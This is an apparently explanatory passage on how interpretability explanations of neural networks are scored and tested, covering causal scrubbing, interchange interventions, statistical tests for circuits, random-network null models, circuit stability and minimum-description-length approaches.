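The scrubbed network's loss of 1.22 is more than twice that of the constant guess. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would score 87%, compared with 72% for the full account. If we set zero at the constant guess instead of at shuffled answers, the full account scores −113%, claims 1 and 3 together score −19%, and claims 1 and 2 together score only 8%.

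The network's confidence explains this. Shuffled answers are wrong 39% of the time and have a loss of 4.30, so each error adds a loss of about 11 on average, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about one in 60,000. Scrubbing makes the network wrong more often but leaves it very confident. The constant guess never incurs such a large loss because it is never confident.

Members of the Redwood team acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison. They maintained that the explanation was still meaningful, and expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's outputs would comfortably beat the constant guess. The scrubbed network's accuracy supports them, since it is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. If the network gave every answer with 82% confidence, its loss would be 0.47, below the constant guess's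 0.573. The explanation therefore captures information about which strings are balanced.

A critic replied that, without far more justification, outsiders had little reason to care about scores worse than a constant guess. This seems a fair criticism of the percentage. The 72% figure depends heavily on a baseline that makes confident but wrong predictions, even though "72% recovered" sounds like most of an explanation. A similar dispute concerns Redwood's second test case, an account of induction heads.

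### False hypotheses with good scores

Nobody knows for certain what algorithm the parenthesis checker uses, so it can't be used to test whether the score reflects an explanation's accuracy. In 2023, researchers using Redwood's software tried causal scrubbing on small computations they had written themselves.

In the first, a graph added four random digits in a fixed order, $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. The researchers scored 24 hypotheses, one for each order. All give the right total, but most are wrong about the intermediate sums. If a hypothesis wrongly identifies the first sum as $x_2 + x_3$, scrubbing swaps in inputs that agree on $x_2 + x_3$ but not on $x_0 + x_1$, so the total is wrong. The score worked well here. Exchanging $x_0$ and $x_1$, which doesn't change the first sum, left the loss at about zero, and hypotheses with more steps wrong had higher losses. Shuffled labels gave a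 squared error of 68.2.

Other examples fooled it. In one, the input was three digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the task was to add all four numbers. The graph added them correctly but then added 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the last number is irrelevant. When scrubbing replaces the last number at random, there are three possible outcomes:

- Half the time the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2.
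- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1. This happens to correct the mistake, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2 because improvements on some inputs cancel out damage on others, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This canceling can only happen when the original computation makes errors that a swap could correct, so scores are less trustworthy when a network performs poorly. Comparing the loss input by input would expose this case, since the error changes by 2 on half of the runs. Redwood preferred to compare averages because an input-by-input comparison would also require explanations to account for a network's random noise.

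Scrubbing also can't distinguish between hypotheses that give equal outputs. One graph computed whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the hypothesis that it computes $x_0 > x_1$ had zero scrubbed loss. The hypothesis correctly describes the outputs, but a reader could easily take it for a description of the method. The two rules also disagree on some inputs outside that range. For $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 2$, only the first inequality holds. A more detailed hypothesis can help identify the method. "This part sorts a list" fits quicksort and merge sort equally well, but an interpretation that maps out quicksort's steps would fail on a network that uses merge sort.

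A false hypothesis can raise a model's score by causing scrubbing to supply correct answers that the model can't compute. For example, a model might play a game in which it must guess a random-looking bit, with easy and hard rounds equally common. In an easy round, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1. In a hard round, they score 10 and −20. "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't compute the bit should guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, for an average of 0.25. Now suppose someone claims that the model's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. When scrubbing a hard round, about half the time the replacement output will come from an easy round in which the model's guess matches the hard round's correct answer. This raises the average to about 2.6, although the claim about hard rounds is false.

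Redwood describes two similar problems that are more likely in real networks. First, some parts of a network hold back a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit may do. On inputs where the rule does apply, these parts only do harm, so an explanation that ignores them will overstate how much the rule contributes and can hide other missing parts. Second, drawing error terms separately can reduce noise. If two error terms always move together and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them independently halves this to 2, so the network looks better because the hypothesis ignored a real connection. This happened with the parenthesis checker, where adding detail to an early version of claim 3 raised the score from 77% to 84% for reasons the team considered unjustified.

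### Adding an adversary

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's addition permit it. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In another of the 2023 examples, the inputs are two random bits, and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The network returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the answer is still wrong half the time and the hypothesis passes. An adversary then adds the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. Scrubbing can now swap only 00 and 10, the two inputs that the network gets right. Swapping them makes the network wrong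 on half of those runs, while it stays wrong on 01 and 11. The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis.

The same procedure fails on the sum with the extra 2. However the adversary divides up the inputs, replacing +1 with −1 remains as common as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. A harsher variant, raised in the discussion of these examples, lets the adversary pick the single worst replacement that the hypothesis permits. If the last number is always +1, the error is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the rest, and the average error rises to 3, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

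Redwood had only an incomplete version of this scheme. In particular, it had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. The team also thought it was probably impossible to build an efficient test that rejects every false explanation. On this view, a good score is evidence for an explanation, but a later argument can overturn that evidence.

### The explanation that everything matters

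A hypothesis can also get a perfect score without being tested. If $I$ is a copy of the network's own graph in which the exact value of every node matters, scrubbing can only replace a value with an identical one. This changes nothing, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. At the other extreme, someone could describe the entire parenthesis checker as a single box that determines whether a string is balanced. This hypothesis has no internal parts to swap, so scrubbing can only exchange answers between strings with the same label, and the score is again 100%.

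Something similar can happen by accident. Causal scrubbing draws its replacements from the dataset, so it can't test a claim about a feature that only one input has. For example, a large collection of web text may contain only one passage with a certain first name in three particular positions and a certain surname in three others, so a claim about that combination of names couldn't be tested.

A score therefore needs a penalty for vagueness. Otherwise a researcher who wanted a high score would stop at claim 1 and its 93%, even though the full account explains much more. Redwood experimented with automatic searches that penalised an explanation for every dimension of the residual stream listed as relevant. This penalises "everything matters", but doesn't obviously penalise the single box. Another idea was to limit how far a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, which would penalise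 both. The team had not settled on an answer.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. Interchange interventions make swaps that should change the answer.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm records whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two records agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small neural network by hand to do the same, with four neurons for each record.

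Start with a base input of two pentagons, then a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. Next, take a source input whose second pair is two triangles, and copy the algorithm's second record from it into the base run. Now both records are positive and the algorithm returns True. If the explanation is right, copying the four corresponding neurons should have the same effect on the network, and it does. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the two outputs agree:

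$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_i\left[\text{output of network after } i = \text{output of algorithm after } i\right].$$

In this case the accuracy is 100%, including on all 531,441 combinations of a base input and two source inputs.

Causal scrubbing would never make the swap just described, because the second pair matches in one input but not in the other. It would copy those neurons' values only from another input with a mismatched second pair, and the expected result would be no change.

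Causal abstraction is the general theory behind interchange interventions, and its full requirement is stricter. Let $\tau$ translate the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i).$$

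Changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. The results must match for every variable in the algorithm, not only the output. Researchers can relax this requirement by averaging similarity over many interventions. Interchange accuracy is the special case that measures how often the outputs match exactly.

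| Method | What it swaps | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Supposedly equivalent values, plus everything supposedly irrelevant | The network's average loss before and after |
| Interchange accuracy | Values that may differ, in the network and the algorithm alike | The two outputs, run by run |
| Full causal abstraction | The same | Every variable in the algorithm |

Because of these differences, causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to an explanation that an interchange intervention rejects. Suppose we claim that both groups of neurons in the shape network hold a complete copy of the input, and that the network checks the first pair using the second group's copy and the second pair using the first group's copy. Under this claim, every detail of both copies matters, so scrubbing can't combine values from different inputs and the score is perfect. For the interchange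 intervention, we copy the first group from an input with two matching pairs into the base run above. The claim predicts True, but the network returns False because its second group still registers a mismatch. The two-bit example also fails, even without a swap, because the network's first bit and the algorithm's second bit disagree on half of the inputs.

Scrubbing is stricter than interchange interventions in other respects. If a component affects the output both directly and through a later component, scrubbing can give each route a value from a different input, while an ordinary interchange intervention gives both routes the same value. An explanation that omits the need for the two routes to agree could therefore pass an interchange test but fail scrubbing. Scrubbing also randomises whatever the explanation leaves out. Interchange interventions on the named parts leave everything else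 as it was in the base run, so an omitted component can still contribute to the output.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems with known explanations, each paired with deliberately broken versions. The only measures that reliably separated the good explanations from the broken ones were causal measures that intervened on the parts an explanation left out as well. The paper's own measure, which does this, passed every test, and its value could stabilise with as few as 30 sampled interventions. The systems were idealised and the translations between levels were built by hand, so the results show what a measure needs in favourable conditions, but not how well it would work on a large language model.

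Méloux and colleagues also warn that even perfect interchange accuracy does not establish a causal abstraction, because it depends only on the output. An algorithm could contain invented intermediate steps that never affect the answer. A flexible enough translation can also give high accuracy even on a random network.

Both kinds of score depend on how the experimenter samples the swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) considers tests that swap each variable with probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$, the score measures how well an explanation survives mild disturbance, and with $p = 0.5$, severe disturbance. These are different claims about the network, so a score means little unless the researcher reports which one it tests. Researchers also usually report a single number from a limited sample, without indicating how far it might be from the true average.

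## Can a circuit be put through a statistical test?

A faithfulness score of 87% means little unless we know what other circuits would score and how much the score would vary with different inputs. Statistical hypothesis testing is one way to find out. A researcher states a null hypothesis, works out what the data would look like if it were true, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability under that hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the real one. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

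Claudia Shi and colleagues designed five statistical tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The equivalence, independence and minimality tests compare a circuit with an ideal, while the sufficiency and partial necessity tests compare it with random circuits from the same network.

### Comparing a circuit with an ideal

The equivalence test starts from the idea that if a circuit is as good as the whole network, each should outperform the other about equally often. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on a random input minus the network's score, where the score might be the logit difference. The null hypothesis is

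$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the null hypothesis holds if the circuit outperforms the network on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The test uses a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the circuit and the network are unlikely to be equivalent. Because the test counts how often the circuit outperforms the network and ignores by how much, a circuit that always did slightly worse would fail.

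The independence test checks whether the rest of the network, once the circuit is removed, still carries information about the task. The null hypothesis is that the scores of this remainder are statistically independent of the scores of the full network. The test measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. To get a reference distribution, the researcher shuffles the network's scores among the inputs many times and recalculates the HSIC each time. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the circuit leaves out some information relevant to the task. But a circuit can pass even if the remainder performs the task well. For example, if the remainder got every answer right by the same margin, its scores would be constant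 and therefore independent of the full network's scores.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges (connections between components). For each edge, it measures how much removing that edge changes the circuit's score on average. To decide how large a change counts, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that the path is useless, and remove one of its new edges. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution for removing useless edges. The null hypothesis is that removing the real edge has a larger effect than 90% of these removals. Rejecting it means that the edge is unnecessary, and one such edge is enough for the circuit to fail. The test divides the 5% significance level by the number of edges, so each edge in a circuit of 100 is tested at 0.05%. This makes it unlikely that a useful edge will be judged unnecessary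 by chance.

Testing edges one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it is not. Suppose one edge adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the output a lot, so both look necessary, yet removing both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal" for this reason. In a weak sense, the circuit contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. In a stronger sense, this is true of every part, and in the strongest sense no smaller circuit would work. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way to retrain a model to shrink the circuit for a behaviour, notes that only a search through all subsets can establish exact minimality. That search is easy for its smallest circuits, which have three edges and so eight subsets, but a circuit of 100 edges has more than $10^{30}$ subsets.

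In all three of these tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so keeping it is the favourable result. (The caption of the paper's results table mistakenly reverses this, but the text treats a kept null hypothesis as a pass.) Passing is weak evidence, because a test with little data rarely rejects anything. Suppose the circuit does worse than the network on 16 of only 20 inputs. If the circuit's true chance of winning were 40%, a result at least this lopsided would occur 5.1% of the time, so the test would not reject the equivalence hypothesis. With the same proportion among 200 inputs, it would clearly reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

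### Comparing a circuit with random ones

For sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis describes an unremarkable circuit, and rejecting it is the favourable result.

The sufficiency test compares the candidate's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. To make a random circuit, Shi and colleagues start with no edges and add random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit reaches a chosen size. They draw 100 of these and count how many are less faithful than the candidate.

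Beating 90 of the 100 is not enough, because a candidate at the borderline would manage that about half the time. If the candidate's long-run rate were exactly 90%, the number of wins $W$ would follow a binomial distribution, with

$$P(W \ge 95) = 0.058, \qquad P(W \ge 96) = 0.024.$$

The candidate must therefore beat at least 96 random circuits to pass at the 5% level. A circuit that beats 95% of all random circuits would win 96 or more comparisons only about 44% of the time, so failing the test is not strong evidence against a circuit either.

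Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the candidate beats the kind of random circuit used in the test. Beating random circuits of the same size shows that the candidate isn't an arbitrary selection of edges. Larger random circuits make the test harder, partly because some of them will contain the whole candidate and should do about as well. If 20% of them contain it, we can't expect the candidate to beat more than 80%, so a 90% standard would be unreasonable.

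The partial necessity test applies the same method to removal. The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Rejecting it means the candidate matters more than most random circuits, even if the network can still partly do the task without it. Shi and colleagues used two reference distributions, one of random circuits drawn only from edges outside the candidate, and one of random circuits drawn from the whole network, which could include some of the candidate's edges.

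### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied their tests to two hard-coded circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The hard-coded ones come from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of a certain token.

Among the circuits from trained models, the induction circuit comes from a two-layer toy model and continues repeated text, for example by completing the second surname in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer toy model and predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with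 a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit beat the network) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit passed only one test, and that result is doubtful. The main text reports that the circuit is minimal, but the appendix lists it among those that failed the minimality test and adds that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from the reference distribution.

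To measure how much of a circuit is unnecessary, which a failed minimality test doesn't show, Shi and colleagues also removed edges in order, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit and 20% of the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges from the indirect-object circuit, which they attribute to complications such as the heads that work against the right answer.

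The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits beat those containing 30%. All four also passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from outside the candidate circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole network. Its result therefore depends on the reference distribution.

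Shi and colleagues also found, oddly, that knocking out the whole of GPT-2 small did less damage than knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit alone. This happened when they replaced values with those from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

Later work has complicated these 2024 results in both directions. Geng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that the published indirect-object circuit chose the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99% of new prompts. This is compatible with the circuit's failure on the equivalence test, where preferring the same name as the network but by a smaller margin counts as a loss.

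The same study gives a reason to be careful with any test that ranks circuits by faithfulness. Geng and colleagues took known circuits, swapped some of their parts to create many alternatives of the same size, and compared them in pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also agreed more often with the network's answers on new prompts (for the greater-than task, whether it gave valid completions more often). With resampling ablation, the worse circuit had the better score in 4–8% of pairs across four tasks in language models. For greater-than, switching to zero ablation raised this from 4% to 53%, and in those pairs the better-scoring circuit was on average about 26 percentage points worse on new prompts. The study also used resampling to measure behaviour on new prompts, which may make resampling look better than it is. Still, a sufficiency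 test that counts which circuit has the better score can give a precise p-value even when the score ranks the circuits wrongly.

Beating random circuits can also be too easy, because a search that selects edges for their effect on the output should beat randomly chosen edges. The comparison also can't single out one circuit as the mechanism if several work equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. Comparison with random circuits is therefore a useful check for complete failure, but a low standard for a finished explanation.

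### The dead salmon and the untrained network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the fish that seemed to respond. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, used this result to argue for correcting for multiple comparisons, which many researchers were not doing.

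A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes called voxels. If each one is tested at a threshold of 0.001, the tests will produce about 130 false positives on average, even when there is no real activity. A multiple-comparison correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The simplest version divides the threshold by the number of tests, as in the minimality test above. After correction, no active areas remained in the salmon. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, criticizes how often people misquote the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

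*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after setting all its weights at random. Such a network has learned nothing, so it cannot contain a mechanism for recognising whether a film review is positive. The researchers ran 300 sentences from reviews through it and looked for correlations between its internal values and the sentences' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level but, like the salmon's active voxels, they were weak and picked out from many attempts. The researchers did not expect them to survive a correction.

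A simple probe trained on the random network's internal values also predicted sentiment with some success, and a correction would not remove this result. The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and random weights scramble this information without destroying it. The probe's accuracy is therefore a real effect and would become more significant with more data. A similar result in a trained network would not show that training had produced a mechanism for sentiment.

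To catch this mistake, a researcher needs a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. The procedure has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a measure of success, $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Reset the network's weights at random $B$ times, apply the same method to each random network, and record each result as $T_b$.
3. Calculate

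$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the result is significant at the 5% level if at most four of them match the trained one, because $5/101$ is just below 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough if none of them matches the trained one.

In trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still carry this information, since much of it is already present in the word embeddings, but these probes give no good evidence that those layers add to it.

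Another experiment shows that the test doesn't reject everything. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, so training had added information about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

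Correcting for multiple tests limits the chance findings that come from testing many heads, layers or edges. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* notes, for brain scans and other research, that such corrections bring the rate of chance findings back towards its intended level but leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Comparing the result with a randomised network addresses a different error, because it exposes effects that are real but come from the inputs, the architecture or an overly flexible method. Neither method shows which explanation is right when several fit the network equally well.

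The choice of null model matters here too. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether training the later layers did. Shi and colleagues draw their random circuits from the trained network itself, so their comparison tests whether the chosen edges are special within that network, not whether the same search would have found an equally faithful circuit in an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the null-model procedure for circuits as well, with faithfulness as the measure of success.

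### Would another analysis find the same circuit?

Shi and colleagues test circuits that have already been found. But researchers increasingly find circuits with automatic methods, which may return a different circuit when the data or settings change. Studies usually measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each share about 89 edges if their overlap is 0.8, and 50 if it is one third.

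Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a popular family of methods that use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, on three tasks and three models, including GPT-2 small. To imitate sampling, they used the bootstrap, which builds a dataset of the same size by drawing inputs from the original with replacement. They made 100 of these datasets and ran the whole search on each. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was higher when they generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80), probably because a bootstrap sample has less variety than a newly generated dataset, since it repeats some inputs and leaves out about 37% of them.

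Some of this variation comes from the network rather than the approximation. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. An edge's effect typically varied from input to input by about half its average size. With the fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Edges near the cut-off can therefore easily fall on either side of it. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

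Changing the settings had larger effects. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the overlap with a typical circuit for the indirect-object task fell as low as 0.07. But the circuits were tiny. An overlap of 0.07 between a circuit of nine edges and one of six means that they shared one edge. The circuits for this task also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so the low overlap is better evidence that the method failed on this task than that several good circuits exist.

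Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, found a similar sensitivity in attribution graphs, the kind of graph behind the rhyming result. In two small models, pruning the same graph with nine combinations of thresholds gave circuits that overlapped by about a third on average. Parekh's remedy is to keep only the edges that survive every setting. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the components in this consensus circuit had about three times the effect of the same number of random components. In a separate analysis, however, an edge's stability correlated only weakly (0.29) with the effect of ablating it.

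In the largest such study, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) fixed the plan of analysis in advance to rule out choosing settings after seeing the results. Mahale analysed the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the plan's threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%. The mean was 14%, about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of the median size, so the searches were finding some real structure. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short standard statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the task to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

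Mahale's comparison with chance shows how much the result can depend on the reference distribution. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones led to conflicting statements less often than random ones did (27% against 42%). Pooling the same circuits across sizes reversed the order (73% against 68%). The pooled comparison is unfair because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component in the network, so all such circuits yield the same statement. The study covers one small model and one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

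Some studies find circuits that stay largely the same from run to run. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps between 0.8 and 1 for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, though from only three runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which repeats the search on many reduced versions of the data, reports an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 runs for each of 100 categories in an image model. These results suggest that better procedures can remove much of the variation. However, a method can return the same wrong circuit every time, so researchers also have to test what the circuit does.

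A circuit can be statistically significant and stable even if its description is wrong. Like simple ablation, the five tests of Shi and colleagues don't check the role that a researcher assigns to each part. Interchange interventions do, and controls can make their results more convincing. For the indirect-object task, *Circuit Condensation* reports swapping the signal that, according to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads carry, and checking whether the answer flipped as their account predicts. It flipped in 65% of cases in the unmodified model and in 93% in a model retrained to concentrate the circuit. The figure was 3% for a random set of edges of the same size and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis. These low control figures make it unlikely that just any intervention would flip the answer, but the prediction failed in more than a third of cases in the original model.

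## Is the explanation with the shortest description the best one?

A complete copy of a network gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing, although it explains nothing. Minimality tests can find idle parts, but they don't show how much accuracy an extra part must add to be worth including. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which comes from information theory, settles this trade-off by measuring an explanation's size and its errors in the same unit, bits. Imagine that a researcher wants to send a colleague a record of what a network does on a list of inputs they both have. The researcher sends an explanation, followed by the corrections the colleague needs to recover the exact record. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total:

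$$\text{description length} = \text{bits to state the explanation} + \text{bits to correct its errors}.$$

Suppose the network gives yes-or-no answers. Explanation A takes 200 bits to state and needs 0.5 bits of correction per input. Explanation B takes 5,000 bits to state but needs only 0.05 bits per input.

| Inputs | Total for A | Total for B | Plain list of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 5,050 | 1,000 |
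| 100,000 | 50,200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

An explanation that gives the network's actual answer a probability of $p$ needs $-\log_2 p$ bits of correction, so 0.5 bits corresponds to a probability of about 71% and 0.05 bits to about 97%. B is more accurate, but on 1,000 inputs it takes five times as many bits as listing the answers. Its extra detail reduces the total number of bits only above about 10,700 inputs.

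This rule penalises the copy of the network, which takes over a billion bits to state for a network with 67 million 16-bit parameters. But, like causal scrubbing, the rule doesn't penalise describing the whole parenthesis checker as a single box, because that description is short and predicts the outputs well. To favour mechanistic explanations, researchers have to include the network's internals in the record. They have tried including activations (the values a network computes on each input) and weights (the parameters it uses to compute them).

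### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. These are relatives of the transcoders behind the rhyme result, and they rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each token, the sender lists the active features and their strengths, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost is at most about

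$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits per token}.$$

An autoencoder for GPT-2 small had 25,000 features, with 65 active at a time. With 7 bits for the strength of each active feature, its code takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 original activations. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature was active at a time. The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for this dictionary seems to come from multiplying two terms that its formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the autoencoder's code is still shorter, but by a smaller margin.

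Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activations. Their method sets a tolerance for error and compares autoencoders that meet it, without counting the bits needed for corrections. They also leave out the size of the dictionary, which becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for the ordinary autoencoder, whose dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The shorter code would save that many bits over roughly 39,000 tokens, whereas the giant dictionary would always take more bits than it saved.

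Researchers usually train autoencoders to keep $L_0$ low, on the assumption that fewer active features are easier to understand. This can encourage feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. For example, suppose two features are each present half the time, independently of each other. With one dictionary entry for each, an average of one entry is active, and reporting which are present takes 2 bits. If three entries replace them, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", the average number of active entries falls to 0.75, but the description grows to 2.43 bits when the code reports each entry separately. Choosing the shortest description would therefore avoid this split, even though the split is sparser. If the two features always occurred together, combining them into a single entry would shorten the description from 2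 bits to 1.

Preferring sparse codes also counts against useful hierarchies. If half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds, a code can first record whether there is an animal and, if there is one, whether it is a bird. This code takes 1.5 bits, compared with 1.62 for separate "bird" and "other animal" entries, but it has more active entries on average.

To test the idea, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. A medium-sized dictionary had the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Features in smaller dictionaries looked like dots or fragments, while those in larger ones resembled whole digits from the dataset. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one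 simple dataset, and the evidence that strokes are the more meaningful units is how they look.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that larger autoencoders describe a model at different resolutions and don't converge on a single most economical account. They also describe the results of a layer's computation without showing how the layer does it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decomposed the weights themselves. Their method looks for components that add up to the network's full set of weights, using three penalties:

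- Faithfulness: the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. This is stricter than faithfulness in the usual sense, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- Minimality: the difference in output when the network runs on only the few components that seem to matter most for the current input.
- Simplicity: a penalty on the rank of each active component, which is roughly the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to.

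The last two penalties approximate a count of bits. With $C$ components, the cost of describing what the network uses on an input $x$ is

$$\text{DL}(x) = \sum_{\text{active } c} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\,\text{rank}(P_c)\right),$$

where $P_c$ is a component, $\log_2 C$ is the cost of naming it, and $\alpha$ is the cost per unit of rank.

This formula determines whether two pieces count as one mechanism. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 8. When two rank-one pieces are both active, describing them takes 36 bits if they are separate and 26 if they are merged. When only one is active, the description takes 18 bits if they are separate and still takes 26 if they are merged. Merging therefore shortens the average description if both are active in more than 44% of the cases where at least one is. If $\alpha$ is 30, the threshold rises to 75%.

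Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms. In one that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6.5% too small. In another, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, though some components also carried part of a second function. This mixing was more common when the computation was spread over two layers. The method often needed extensive tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

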